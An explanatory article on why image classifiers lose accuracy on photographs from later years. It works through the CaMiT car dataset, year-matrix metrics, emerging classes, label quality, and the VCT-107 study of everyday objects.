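# Why image classifiers lose accuracy on pictures from later years

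## What does it mean for an image classifier to lose accuracy on later years?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. People collect labelled pictures from some period, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. They usually keep using the classifier after that period ends. It has lost accuracy on later years if it labels a smaller share of newer pictures correctly than of pictures from the training period that it wasn't trained on. Researchers call the cause temporal distribution shift, which is a change over time in the mix of pictures and labels.

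The Citroën C3 is a small French hatchback. All the C3s on the road in 2007 belonged to the first generation, on sale since 2002. Citroën brought out a second generation in late 2009 and a third in 2016, with a new front and optional protective mouldings along the sides, but kept the name. A classifier whose C3 examples all date from 2007 has seen only the first generation, so when given a photograph of the 2016 car, it may well return the name of some other small hatchback, even though nothing in the program has broken. In *CaMiT*, a dataset of dated car photographs, Lin, Ambaw and colleagues (2025) measured how much the pictures of each car model differ from year to year. For the C3, they place the turning point in 2016, when the third generation arrived.

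Cars stay on the road for more than a decade, so photographs from 2018 show old C3s alongside new ones. The classifier from 2007 can still recognize the old ones, so its accuracy on the C3 will probably fall gradually as new cars replace them.

### The parts of a classifier

Most current image classifiers have two parts, an encoder and a classifier head, and either can go out of date. The encoder, or backbone, turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding (384 or 768 numbers in the encoders that Lin and colleagues used). A good encoder produces similar embeddings for pictures of similar things. The classifier head then assigns the embedding to a class.

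Pretraining is the long first round of training that sets the encoder's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, often using pictures without class labels. In-domain pretraining uses only images of the kind the encoder will later classify, such as car photographs for a car classifier. A generalist model is pretrained on very large and varied collections. CLIP, first released by OpenAI, learned from images paired with text, and Meta's DINOv2 learned from images alone. An encoder is called frozen if the developer leaves its weights unchanged after pretraining and trains only a head on top.

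The head can be very simple. A linear probe is a single linear layer trained on the embeddings of a frozen encoder. It computes one weighted sum per class and picks the class with the highest sum. An even simpler head, the nearest-class-mean (NCM) classifier, stores the average embedding of each class and picks the class whose average is closest to the image's embedding.

LoRA adaptation, a lighter kind of fine-tuning, is an option when a frozen encoder is not good enough and full retraining takes too much compute. It keeps an original weight matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, and training changes only those two. A 768 by 768 matrix holds 589,824 weights, while a pair of thin matrices at rank 8, the setting Lin and colleagues chose, holds 12,288, or about 2% as many.

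A hypothetical example shows how the NCM head fails on the C3. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, so that each picture was an arrow on a sheet of paper, and the head judged closeness by the angle between arrows. In 2007, the average C3 points at 20 degrees and the average Peugeot 207 at 60. A C3 photographed that year points at 25 degrees, 5 from the C3 average and 35 from the Peugeot average, so the head classifies it correctly. A third-generation C3 points at 45 degrees, 25 from the old C3 average but only 15 from the Peugeot average, so the head labels it "Peugeot 207". Updating the head by moving the C3 average could fix this, as could changing the encoder so that both generations of C3 land close together.

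### What can change between two years

If X is a picture and Y is its label, a year of data has a joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives how often each kind of picture occurs with each label. In *Drift Happens*, a comparison of model designs on data that span many years, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) sort the possible changes in this distribution into three types.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the picture, stays fixed. For example, when phone cameras replace compact cameras, the same cars appear with different colours and sharpness, but the right label for any particular picture doesn't change. On a strict reading, the redesigned C3 is also a case of covariate shift, because a picture of the 2016 car has only one right label, and no such pictures existed in 2007 to be labelled differently.

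Label shift is a change in P(Y), the share of each label. If a city's taxi firms replace one car model with another, street photographs will contain fewer of the old model and more of the new one, although neither car looks different. This causes errors in a head that has learned how common each class used to be. If a blurred picture fits both models equally well and the old model makes up 80% of the two, the best guess is the old model. Once the shares reverse, that guess is wrong 80% of the time. An NCM head ignores how common a class is, so it avoids this error, but it also can't use the shares to guess better while they hold. The categories of shift overlap in this example, since P(Y | X) for the blurred picture changes along with P(Y). Holzinger and Colletti warn that the forms of shift rarely occur alone.

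Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), meaning that the correct label for the same picture has changed. Citroën sold a three-door car called the DS3 from 2010. In 2016 it spun off its DS line as a separate brand, which continued to sell the car. For a classifier that names the manufacturer, the correct label for nearly the same car was "Citroën" in 2012 and "DS" in 2017. A better encoder does not help, because the rule connecting pictures to labels has changed.

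"Concept drift" also has a broader sense. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026), which proposes new measures of temporal shift, uses the term for any change in P(X, Y) that affects a model's predictions. That definition would cover all of the examples above. The narrow sense is more useful for finding causes because it picks out the cases where old labels have become wrong.

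These definitions all work best with a fixed list of labels, but in practice the list changes. The Kia Stinger went on sale in 2017, and a classification head built from 2007 photographs has no output for it, so the classifier will get every Stinger in the test wrong. A class that appears in the test year but had no examples in the training year is called an emerging class. Suppose a test year has 150 classes with the same number of pictures each, and 15 of them are emerging. A classifier trained on the earlier year can then score at most 90%, and one that gets 80% of the familiar cars right will score 72%. It loses those eight points even if the familiar cars look the same as before. The same kind of loss occurs when the test year is older and contains cars that had dropped out of the data by the training year.

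Whether a reported loss includes this effect depends on the test. In the *Appendix for "CaMiT"* (2025), Lin and colleagues test on every labelled class of the test year, whether or not the training year contained it. Their test set has 30 pictures of each car model in each year, so all models present in a given year have equal shares, and label shift can affect the test only through models that appear or disappear between years. A benchmark with the same two labels in every year, such as the school portraits that several studies use, has no emerging classes.

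These changes happen over years. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) studied a largely unrelated problem, which is how accuracy varies between neighbouring frames of the same video. They took one frame from each of 3,139 videos, gathered up to ten frames on either side (about 0.3 seconds), and had human reviewers remove any that did not look similar to the first. They then scored each classifier on its worst frame in each set. Median accuracy fell by 16 points on one of their two datasets and by 10 on the other. Because an object keeps the same design and name from one frame to the next, the test measures sensitivity to tiny changes in the image. A classifier could pass it perfectly and still fail on every third-generation C3.

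### The year matrix

To measure loss over years, a researcher can train one classifier per year and test each of them on every year. Let A(i, j) be the accuracy of the classifier trained on year i and tested on year j. Arranged with one row per training year and one column per test year, these numbers form a year matrix. Here is an invented one with three years, in per cent:

| | Tested on year 1 | Tested on year 2 | Tested on year 3 |
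|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on year 1 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Trained on year 2 | 72 | 78 | 69 |
| Trained on year 3 | 65 | 71 | 76 |

Reading along a row to the right of the diagonal, one follows a single classifier as it ages. Reading down a column, one holds the test pictures fixed and changes the classifier. Lin and colleagues condense a matrix of r years into four averages:

- Overall accuracy = (1 / r²) × the sum of A(i, j) over all i and j
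- Same-year accuracy = (1 / r) × the sum of A(i, i) over all i
- Earlier-year accuracy = (2 / (r(r − 1))) × the sum of A(i, j) over all pairs with j < i
- Later-year accuracy = (2 / (r(r − 1))) × the sum of A(i, j) over all pairs with j > i

The odd-looking factor in the last two is just one divided by the number of cells on that side of the diagonal. In the example, the nine cells add up to 641, which gives an overall accuracy of 71.2%. Same-year accuracy is (80 + 78 + 76) / 3 = 78.0%. Earlier-year accuracy takes the cells below the diagonal, (72 + 65 + 71) / 3 = 69.3%, and later-year accuracy the cells above it, (70 + 60 + 69) / 3 = 66.3%. The later-year loss is same-year accuracy minus later-year accuracy, here 11.7 percentage points. (As a share of the original 78% it would be 15%, so it matters which of the two a study reports.)

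Averages of this kind don't show how far the test years are from the training year. The later-year figure of 66.3% combines two tests one year ahead, at 70% and 69%, with one test two years ahead, at 60%. In a matrix of r consecutive years, the average gap between the training year and a later test year is (r + 1) / 3 years. This is six years for the 17 labelled years of car photographs in CaMiT, and about 28 years for school portraits from 1930 to 2013. Two datasets could therefore change at the same pace and still show very different later-year losses because one covers more years.

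A classifier may score lower on a later year because it is out of date or because that year's pictures are harder for everyone. Iovine and colleagues emphasize this point, which is easy to see in the example.

The classifier trained on year 1 scores 80% on pictures from its own year and 60% on pictures from year 3, a drop of 20 points. But the classifier trained on year 3 scores only 76% on pictures from that year. So 4 of the 20 points are lost because the year 3 pictures are harder, and training on year 3 would have recovered the other 16.

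Iovine and colleagues therefore divide each cell by the diagonal cell of its column, A(i, j) / A(j, j), which here gives 60 / 76, or 0.79. The correction can be large. On the school portraits around 1970, one of their models had same-year accuracy of about 99% and later-year accuracy of about 77%, yet it kept roughly 90% of the accuracy that retraining on the later years would have given. But the diagonal cell also depends on how many training pictures are available for that year. If there are few, the retrained classifier is poor, and the ratio makes the old one look better than it is. When the old classifier beats the retrained one, Iovine and colleagues cap the ratio at 1.

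In the example, accuracy in the later-year cells is on average 13.0 points lower than in the diagonal cell of the same row, and 10.3 points lower than in the diagonal cell of the same column. The later-year loss of 11.7 is the midpoint of these two averages, and simple algebra shows that this holds for any complete year matrix. The later-year loss therefore removes half of the effect of harder years.

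### One year of training, or every year so far

So far, each row has represented a classifier trained on a single year. Lin and colleagues build their basic car matrices this way, with a frozen encoder and a new NCM head for each year. In *Temporal Dynamics in Visual Data*, Pégeot, Feillet and colleagues (2025) use a similar method for everyday objects, plants and animals. They divide 14 years of photographs into five periods, train linear probes on one period and test them on the others.

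Holzinger and Colletti instead train the classifier in row i on all data up to and including period i. This is closer to what a company would do, since few people throw away last year's labelled pictures. It also changes what the cells mean. Below the diagonal, the one-year design asks how a classifier copes with years it had no pictures from, whereas in the cumulative design those years were part of the training data, and the cells show only whether the classifier still handles them. Lower rows also have more training data than upper ones, so an improvement down a column may come from quantity as much as from recency. And fewer classes count as emerging, because a car model that is missing from one year's data may well have appeared in an earlier year. (Anyone comparing the published heat maps should check the axes as well. Holzinger and Colletti draw time running upwards, which puts the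 earlier-year cells at the upper left, while Lin and colleagues have them at the lower left.)

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of five datasets with dated examples, has two evaluation procedures. The main one trains a classifier once on all data up to a split year and averages its accuracy over all later years, which amounts to a single row of a cumulative matrix. The other moves through the data one time step at a time and tests each classifier only on the next few steps, which keeps the gaps between training and testing short. Neither gives a number comparable to the later-year loss from a full one-year matrix.

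The choice of training years alone can change accuracy considerably. Lin and colleagues ran a version of NCM that keeps a running average for each class. If a car model has 300 old pictures and 100 new ones, its stored average moves a quarter of the way towards the average of the new ones. On the smaller of their two in-domain encoders, without LoRA adaptation, the one-year heads reached an overall accuracy of 55.9% and the running averages reached 64.4%. Both used the same encoder and test pictures, so the 8.5-point gain comes entirely from letting the head use earlier years as well.

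## How much accuracy do car classifiers lose on later years?

Car classifiers lose about nine percentage points of accuracy on later years in the main experiment on CaMiT, which Lin and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. This is an average over gaps of one to 16 years. The classifiers' encoders learned from car photographs dated 2005 to 2007 and then stayed frozen, while a new head was trained for each year. The share of the accuracy loss that comes from changes in the cars depends on how the pictures were chosen, labelled and dated.

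### From Flickr photographs to car crops

Lin and colleagues needed reliably dated pictures of the same car models over many years. They first tried Google Images, which lets users limit a search to a range of dates. For the test query "Renault Twingo", they couldn't extract a publication date for 49.55% of the results, and the dates of the others often didn't match the year they had asked for. They also considered TIC-DataComp, a collection of nearly 13 billion dated web images, but it had enough pictures of cars only from 2017 onward. So they turned to Flickr, a photo-sharing site that has been running since 2004 and stores dates with its pictures.

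Lin's team wrote 425 queries, made up of brands, models and body types such as "hatchback", and collected up to 5,000 pictures per query for each year from 2005 to 2023, for a total of 7.5 million. Removing duplicates and pictures with no detectable car left 4.9 million. A detection program drew 13.22 million boxes around the cars in these pictures, and the team discarded nearly half of the boxes because they were too small (under 64 pixels on a side) or too uncertain. They then used Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model that answers questions about images, to identify and remove interiors, extreme close-ups and toy cars. Finally, they dropped boxes in which another car covered more than a fifth of the area.

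This produced 5.87 million crops, each a picture trimmed to a single car. All the classification experiments use crops, so changes in streets and backgrounds can have only a small effect on the results.

### Labelling by agreement

Qwen also made the first attempt at naming each car, and gave an answer for 3.49 million crops, in about 45,000 combinations of brand and model. Lin and colleagues matched these against a list of car models from Wikipedia and dropped the rare ones, which left around 300 models and 1.88 million crops. They showed each crop to OpenAI's GPT-4o with Qwen's answer, and asked it to confirm the answer or give a better one. In early trials this worked better than asking GPT-4o with no suggestion, but it makes the two models' answers less independent, because GPT-4o may confirm a wrong answer that it would not have given by itself.

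To get two more predictions for comparison, they trained an encoder on all 5.87 million crops and fine-tuned one classifier on Qwen's labels and another on GPT-4o's. They kept a crop only if Qwen, GPT-4o and both classifiers agreed on the car's brand and model. This left 849,000 of the 1.88 million crops, covering 204 car models.

Four votes of this kind are worth less than four independent ones. The last two classifiers learned from the answers of the first two, so if Qwen regularly mistakes one hatchback for another, the mistake could spread to all four. Only people could catch that. Three annotators checked 20,000 crops of 20 models, deciding by majority, and found 98.8% of the labels correct. They then checked 100 crops of each of the 204 models. Fourteen models had five or more errors, and Lin's team removed them. This left the final 787,000 labelled crops of 190 models, dated 2007 to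 2023, with an estimated accuracy of 99.6%. (In the main text, Lin and colleagues mention only 100 crops for this last check, but 14 models with at least five errors each would mean 70 errors among 100 crops, so the appendix must be right that it was 100 per model.)

The 99.6% figure is slightly inflated because the same sample was used both to remove bad models and to grade the rest. Still, even if 2% of the labels were wrong, they could not cause a nine-point loss unless nearly all the errors were in particular years.

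The agreement rule is a bigger concern than the remaining errors. It removes every crop on which the four models disagree, and many of those were probably hard to classify because of odd angles, poor light, or car models that look alike from behind. A classifier will therefore tend to score higher on CaMiT than it would on all cars in the original photographs. If Qwen and GPT-4o recognized the newest designs less reliably than older ones, the rule also removed a larger share of the new designs, and the measured loss is too small. Two of the four voting models were built from an encoder trained with MoCo v3, the method also used for the in-domain models in the experiments, so the remaining crops may suit those models slightly better than they suit CLIP or DINOv2.

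For every car model and year with enough labelled crops, Lin's team set aside 30 for testing and used the rest for training, keeping all crops from the same photograph in the same set. The test set has 94,000 crops, or about 5,500 per year, so the random choice of test crops should shift a year's accuracy by little more than a percentage point either way. A single car model in a single year has only 30 test crops, so chance can easily shift its accuracy by 15 points.

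### The static experiment

Lin and colleagues pretrained their encoders on 1.9 million car crops from 2005 to 2007, without labels for the car model. They used MoCo v3, which makes two altered versions of each crop by changing the framing and colours, blurring it or flipping it left to right. It then trains the encoder to produce similar embeddings for two versions of the same crop and dissimilar embeddings for versions of different crops. The team trained two sizes of encoder this way, ViT-S and ViT-B, which has about four times as many weights as ViT-S. Starting from weights already trained on ImageNet, a general photo collection, gave consistently worse results than starting from random weights.

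They then froze the encoder and built one NCM head for each year from 2007 to 2023, using that year's labelled training crops. They tested each of the 17 heads on all 17 years, which gives a year matrix of 289 cells. In another version, they adapted the encoder with LoRA on the labelled crops from 2007 only before freezing it.

Lin and colleagues obtained these averages, in per cent (the losses, in points, follow by subtraction):

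| Encoder | Same-year accuracy | Later-year accuracy | Earlier-year accuracy | Later-year loss | Loss on earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 65.9 | 56.6 | 54.0 | 9.3 | 11.9 |
| ViT-B | 73.0 | 63.9 | 59.7 | 9.1 | 13.3 |
| ViT-B with LoRA | 76.5 | 67.4 | 63.2 | 9.1 | 13.3 |

The ViT-B classifier gets 27.0% of cars wrong in the head's own year and 36.1% in later years, which is a third more. Over the average gap of six years, this nine-point drop in accuracy is about one and a half points per year. The drop grows with the gap, but it may not grow at a steady rate.

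A larger encoder raises accuracy everywhere but hardly changes the later-year loss. LoRA adaptation of ViT-B doesn't change the loss at all, because it adds 3.5 points to each of the three averages. These gains are still useful, since users care about how many cars the classifier gets right next year, and a better encoder can more than make up for several years of change. With LoRA, the ViT-S encoder reaches 65.8% accuracy on later years, about the same as its same-year accuracy without LoRA.

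Part of the advantage in the same-year cells might come from repeated photographs of the same car rather than from changes in the cars. The 337,000 Flickr users behind CaMiT contributed 17 crops each on average, and someone who photographs a Pagani Zonda at a motor show will probably upload more than one picture of it. The split keeps crops from one photograph together, but it can put one photograph of a car in training and another from the same afternoon in testing. That would give the head for that year an advantage, though probably a very small one, because a stored average combines about 220 crops. The advantage would also be the same whether the other year was one year away or ten, so it can't explain why the drop grows with the gap.

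### An old head and an old encoder

The year matrix shows two kinds of ageing. One appears along a row, where the head goes out of date, as in the example of the C3 and the Peugeot 207. Building a new head from recent labelled pictures fixes this.

Each head on the diagonal is tested on pictures from the year it was trained on, such as a 2020 head on 2020 pictures, so an outdated head can't explain a fall in accuracy from the upper left to the lower right. Lin and colleagues find that same-year accuracy falls gradually for the in-domain encoders, and they attribute this to the frozen encoder becoming obsolete. The encoder learned from photographs taken up to 2007 which details distinguish one car from another. If two crossovers from 2018 differ mainly in the shape of their LED headlights, the encoder may give them nearly the same embedding, and then even a head trained on 2018 labels can't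 separate them.

Same-year accuracy could also fall for reasons unrelated to the encoder. By 2018, one stored average has to represent three generations of C3, and the average of three different-looking cars may not be close to any of them. There are also more car models to choose from in later years than in 2007. Both problems would affect every encoder, but Lin and his co-authors report that same-year accuracy is more stable, though lower, for the generalist models. Retraining also suggests that the encoder contributes to the decline. When they updated the ViT-S encoder each year on a mixture of old and new photographs, its average same-year accuracy rose from 65.9% to 69.0%, although the extra rounds of training may account for some of the gain.

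The in-domain classifiers lose more accuracy on earlier years than on later ones. Averaged over the same gaps in years, the ViT-B encoder scores 63.9% when an older head classifies newer pictures and 59.7% when a newer head classifies older pictures. The loss on earlier years doesn't fit forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills as they learn new ones, although Lin and colleagues connect the two. The encoder never changes and each head is built from scratch, so nothing is learned and then overwritten.

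A better explanation is that the encoder is suited to early cars, and that heads built from its embeddings of later cars are worse. CLIP, whose pretraining wasn't limited to early cars, is almost equally accurate on later years (50.8%) and earlier ones (50.9%). After LoRA adaptation on the 2007 labels, its accuracy is 66.3% on later years and 63.9% on earlier ones. The photographs and class lists are the same in both cases, so the gap between later and earlier years must come from adapting the encoder to 2007. It is less clear why this makes new heads do worse on old pictures than old heads do on new ones.

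The cleanest test would reverse the experiment by pretraining an encoder on photographs from 2021 to 2023 and checking whether same-year accuracy rises towards the present. CaMiT doesn't have enough photographs from those years for an equally large pretraining set, because it has only 200,000 pretraining crops for each year after 2007, compared with 1.9 million for 2005 to 2007.

Each row of the matrix keeps both the encoder and the head fixed, so the nine-point loss comes partly from the ageing of each. A company that trains a new head every year but keeps the same encoder would remove only the part of the loss that comes from the head.

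### Cars that the head has no name for

The test sets include emerging classes, so the accuracy loss on later years includes both errors on known cars that have become harder to recognize and errors on new cars that the classifiers could never have named.

In an invented example, a classification head scores 70% on pictures from its own year and 55% on pictures from ten years later, when 15% of the test pictures show car models it was never trained on. It can't name those models, so the most it could score is 85%, and its accuracy on the models it knows is 55 / 85 = 64.7%. Of the 15 points lost, only 5.3 come from lower accuracy on known models, and the other 9.7 come from models missing from its list of classes. An engineer who saw only the two scores might spend months making the encoder more robust when the main problem was the outdated list.

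Lin and colleagues attribute the loss on later years mainly to emerging classes and only secondarily to changes in existing ones. If so, most of the reported loss would be weak evidence of how cars have changed in appearance. But they give no separate score for known models, and their own counts make the claim hard to accept.

A classifier head cannot name car models that are missing from its training year, but this explains at most about four of the nine points that the ViT-B classifier lost on later years. With 190 models and 17 years, there are 3,230 possible combinations. The test set has 94,000 crops, with 30 for each combination that is present, so about 3,130 combinations are present and about 100, or 3%, are missing. Averaged over all pairs of different training and test years, about 3% of the test pictures therefore show a car that the head cannot name. If all of these pictures came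 from years later than the training year, the share there would double to about 6%. The ViT-B classifier gets around 70% of known cars right, so the missing names would lower its accuracy by about four points.

One number seems to contradict this estimate. The average number of training crops, presumably per model and year, is given as 244, and at that rate the 693,000 training crops would fill only 2,840 combinations. Then 12% would be missing, and emerging classes could explain nearly all of the loss. But 2,840 combinations would need only 85,000 test crops, well short of 94,000. The likely explanation is that the average covers something else: dividing all 787,000 labelled crops, test crops included, by all 3,230 combinations gives 244. (Anyone who wants to replace the estimate with an exact count can probably do so, because Lin and colleagues put the training annotations on Hugging Face,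 a site for sharing models and data, in May 2025.)

The results on earlier years are also evidence against emerging classes being the main cause. Cars rarely vanish from photographs within a few years of going out of production, so a head from 2020 has a stored average for nearly every car in the 2010 test set. Yet the loss is larger on earlier years than on later ones, at 13.3 points for ViT-B. The later head will make a few extra mistakes because it has more car models to choose from, including some that didn't exist in 2010. But the losses in the two directions add up to 22.4 points, and cars whose class the head lacks can account for only about four of those points in total.

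So most of the average loss is probably a real loss on familiar car models, though this doesn't hold for every cell. Going by launch dates, roughly 30 of the 190 models, including the Porsche Macan, the Bugatti Chiron and the Kia Stinger, went on sale after 2007. The 2007 head can therefore score at most about 84% on pictures from 2023, close to the invented case. New car models matter much less over a gap of two or three years.

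### The date of the photograph and the date of the car

CaMiT sorts pictures by the year they were taken, which may be long after the year the car was made. *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026) cites a figure of roughly 16 years for the average lifespan of American passenger vehicles.

The loss over years combines the effects of redesign and wear. A C3 from 2003 has the same shape in 2018, but by then it may have faded paint, a dented door and different wheels. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest separating the two effects by matching the photographs to release dates or registration records. This separation is unnecessary for measuring how fast a classifier goes out of date, since real traffic contains worn cars too, but it matters for explaining the loss, because wear alone could reduce accuracy on a car model that was never redesigned.

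Old cars also reduce the measured effect of redesigns. Suppose that ten years after the training year, half of the photographed cars still have the old design. The head gets 75% of these right, as it did at the start, but only 45% of the redesigned ones. Its overall accuracy is then 60%, so the year matrix shows a loss of 15 points, although the loss on redesigned cars is 30. The nine-point loss in CaMiT could similarly understate the loss on redesigned cars, and a car park full of new rental cars would be a much harder test than the average Flickr picture from the same year.

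Lin and colleagues point out that earlier car datasets often record when a car was produced but not when it was photographed. Separating the effects of redesign from those of wear requires both dates for the same picture. VMMRdb, one such dataset, has 291,752 images in 9,170 classes and covers cars up to the 2016 model year.

CaMiT probably dates each photo by when it was taken, but this is not certain. The main text refers to the year a photo was published. In the appendix, Lin and colleagues describe limiting their Flickr searches by the date taken, and they list the upload date separately among the information they collected. The date taken is more likely because the appendix gives the actual search settings. *Temporal Dynamics in Visual Data*, which comes from the same laboratory and also uses Flickr, tags its images by publication date, so a "year" may mean slightly different things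 in the two datasets.

Most pictures were probably uploaded close to the date they were taken, but the two dates differ when someone uploads an old holiday album years later. The date taken can also be wrong, because a camera with a wrongly set clock stamps the wrong year on every picture, and a scanned print may carry the date of the scan. The team checked Google's dates and rejected them, but they describe no such check of Flickr's. Wrong dates put some 2009 pictures among those from 2014, which makes the years look more alike than they are. This probably reduces the measured loss, if it affects it at all.

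### Which cars people upload to Flickr

Flickr users photograph cars they find interesting, and the 190 models include four Ferraris, four Lamborghinis, two Bugattis and two Paganis. Every model has 30 test crops in each test year, so each of these counts as much towards the average accuracy as the Volkswagen Golf. On a real street, the Golf would appear thousands of times more often than the Pagani. A traffic camera running the same classifier could therefore be more or less accurate than the averages, depending on how well it handled the few dozen models that make up most of the traffic.

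The list also leans towards Europe, which accounts for 99 of the 190 models, compared with 60 from Asia and 31 from America. Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to where cars were produced in the period and partly to Flickr's geographic skew. The list includes no Chinese brands, although the search terms included the Chinese electric carmaker Xpeng. The only Tesla models are the Model S and the Roadster.

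CaMiT's inclusion rules also tend to keep out recent cars. A model needed at least 31 labelled crops in each of at least five years, and the data end in 2023, so no model that appeared after 2019 could qualify. Classifiers trained before these cars appeared would have got them all wrong. Including them would therefore increase the total loss in 2022 and 2023, and emerging classes would account for more than the estimated four points of the later-year loss.

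Finally, the photographers may have changed over the 17 years, as well as the cars. If enthusiasts with good cameras made up more of Flickr's users in one period than in another, the pictures would differ in angle, lighting and sharpness even for a car like the Citroën 2CV, whose design didn't change. The average model has pictures from 1,276 different users, which gives some protection against this problem. But a slow shift across all users is still possible, and CaMiT has no second source of photographs to check against.

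## What changes in the pictures, and for which kinds of object?

Human-made objects change most between earlier and later photographs, and animals and plants change least. The main evidence is VCT-107, a dataset that Pégeot, Feillet and colleagues built from Flickr photographs of everyday things. The most obvious reason for the difference is that people redesign objects, but pictures of the same class can also change in other ways.

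Manufacturers redesign products and keep the name. Computer-vision researchers had long studied classifiers that fail on pictures from a different camera or viewpoint. Around 2013, *Does Evolution cause a Domain Shift?*, by Rematas, Fernando and colleagues, added design changes to the list of causes, using the telephone and the Mercedes E-Class as examples. The longer people keep an object, the longer a redesign takes to appear in their photographs. Lin and colleagues cite average lifespans of 11 and 14 years for cars, whereas most people wear out a pair of sneakers much sooner.

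Some variants of an object can become more or less popular even if the variants themselves stay the same. Between 2007 and 2020, some dog breeds came into fashion and others went out, so the typical picture labelled "dog" changed. Old variants can also stay popular with photographers. The sample pictures of cars in *Temporal Dynamics in Visual Data* include vintage models in both the earliest and the latest period.

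Cameras change too, and newer ones do better in poor light. The people who upload pictures also change. If a site gains users in Japan and loses them in Texas, its pictures of houses will look different even if no house has changed. People may also photograph the same thing differently, for example by taking close-ups of their lunch where they once photographed the whole table.

### 107 everyday classes

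VCT-107 started with 439 candidate classes, which came from asking ChatGPT for 50 popular types of thing in each of nine topics, such as animals, vehicles and household objects. For each class, the team collected up to 3,000 Flickr pictures per year from five two-year periods: 2007–2008, 2010–2011, 2013–2014, 2016–2017 and 2019–2020. The one-year gaps make the periods easier to tell apart. The team also tried 2022–2023 but found too few pictures.

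This produced nearly 11 million pictures, too many to label one at a time. The team used DINOv2 embeddings to sort each class's pictures from each year into 50 clusters of similar ones. An annotator then saw up to ten pictures from a cluster, ordered from most to least typical, and marked the last one that still showed the object. Three people had to agree on each test picture, and they agreed on over 98% of those they checked.

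The final dataset has 951,176 pictures in 107 classes. Each class needed at least 140 usable pictures in every year collected, so classes that emerged later can't contribute to any loss of accuracy. But this rule also excludes some of the things that changed most. For example, few people owned a tablet computer in 2007, so that class is unlikely to have qualified.

The mix of topics also matters, because an average over all 107 classes describes natural things more than manufactured ones. Pégeot, Feillet and colleagues (2025), in their *Supplementary Material*, list 31 classes of animals and 25 of plants, which together make up more than half of the dataset. The rest are 11 classes of vehicles, eight each of clothing, food and buildings, seven each of household objects and sporting equipment, and two of electronic devices (laptops and headphones).

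### Which topics lose accuracy

To compare topics, the team trained linear probes on a frozen DINOv2 encoder, using 200 pictures per class from a single period, and tested them on 80 pictures per class from each period. Over all classes, accuracy was on average 3.8% lower on other periods than on the training period. Human-made classes lost more accuracy than natural ones, and the loss also varied among human-made topics, with household objects, for example, losing more than sporting equipment. The team left out electronic devices because that topic had only two classes, although laptops probably changed as much as anything in the dataset.

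Part of the loss could come from harder pictures in the later years. The team checked this with CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with the written names of the classes and needs no training pictures from VCT-107. Its accuracy was 86.6% on 2007–2008 and 84.0% on 2019–2020. The newest pictures therefore seem slightly harder, though CLIP may also be better at recognizing older designs. Harder pictures can't explain the whole pattern, because the difference is too small and heads trained on late periods also lose accuracy on early ones.

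The topics with the largest losses may not be those whose pictures changed most. Household objects and clothing were the hardest topics even when training and test pictures came from the same period, and animals and plants were the easiest. The same amount of change can reduce accuracy more in one topic than in another. For example, a small change in a hoodie could lead a classifier to label it a T-shirt, while a giraffe would have to change much more to be labelled a zebra.

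The plants are some evidence against this explanation. Many of the 25 plant classes are garden flowers, including the crocus, the iris and the hyacinth, and a person who doesn't garden could easily confuse them. If similar classes were enough to cause a large loss, plants should have lost more than they did.

Broad classes can also hide changes in the pictures. VCT-107 has a single class for all cars, so a redesign that makes the C3 look like another hatchback may not lower accuracy, as long as the car doesn't look like something from another class, such as a tram. Finding out how much the pictures themselves changed requires a measure that doesn't depend on which other classes are on the list.

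### Measuring change without a classifier

Such a measure compares two sets of embeddings, for example of all chairs from 2007–2008 and all chairs from 2019–2020. The simplest is the distance between the two average embeddings, which is also how far an NCM head's stored average would have to move. But the averages can stay the same even as the pictures become more varied.

The Fréchet distance takes account of the spread too. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average embeddings of the two sets. Let Σ₁ and Σ₂ be their covariance matrices, which record how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Then

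Fréchet distance = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and the power ½ is a matrix square root. If each embedding were a single number, this would reduce to the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Suppose old chairs average 20 with a standard deviation of 3, and new chairs average 26 with a standard deviation of 5. The distance is then 6² + 2² = 40. (Researchers usually call it the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, after the Inception network that first supplied the embeddings.)

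The kernel distance, or KID, works on pairs of pictures. A kernel k(x, y) is a function that scores how similar two embeddings are, and the usual choice is (x·y/d + 1)³, where x·y is the dot product and d the number of coordinates. For m pictures x in the first set and n pictures y in the second,

Kernel distance = (1 / (m(m − 1))) × the sum of k(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i ≠ j
+ (1 / (n(n − 1))) × the sum of k(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all i ≠ j
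− (2 / (mn)) × the sum of k(xᵢ, yⱼ) over all i and j

It is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. If the two sets come from the same source, pictures are as similar across the sets as within them, so the terms cancel on average.

That last property makes the kernel distance better for small samples. The Fréchet distance between two samples from the same source is nearly always above zero, because their averages almost never match exactly. If each embedding is a single number with a standard deviation of 10, and each sample has 30 pictures, chance differences between the averages alone add about 6.7 to the distance. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, and these errors add up across them. The kernel formula avoids this because it never compares a picture with itself, so its errors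 cancel out on average, though a single estimate from a few pictures can still be far off.

Small samples are a problem in both datasets. CaMiT has too few labelled crops per car model and year to determine a covariance matrix with several hundred rows, so Lin and colleagues chose the kernel distance. VCT-107 has more pictures per class, but it has only 587 pictures of hoodies from 2010–2011, fewer than the 768 numbers DINOv2 uses to represent each picture.

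### Can a distance predict a loss?

*Temporal Dynamics in Visual Data* uses four distances, computed for each class and each pair of periods and then averaged by topic. The first two are the distance between averages and the Fréchet distance. The third, the energy distance, compares how far apart pictures are between the two sets with how far apart they are within each set. The fourth, the Sinkhorn distance, approximates the least total movement needed to turn one set of embeddings into the other.

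All four measures generally rose with the loss of accuracy. The Fréchet and Sinkhorn distances were also highest for the two topics that lost the most. For every topic, the Fréchet distance grew with the number of years between the periods. These results make it more plausible that pictures of human-made things changed more, and that the larger losses don't come only from classes that are easy to confuse.

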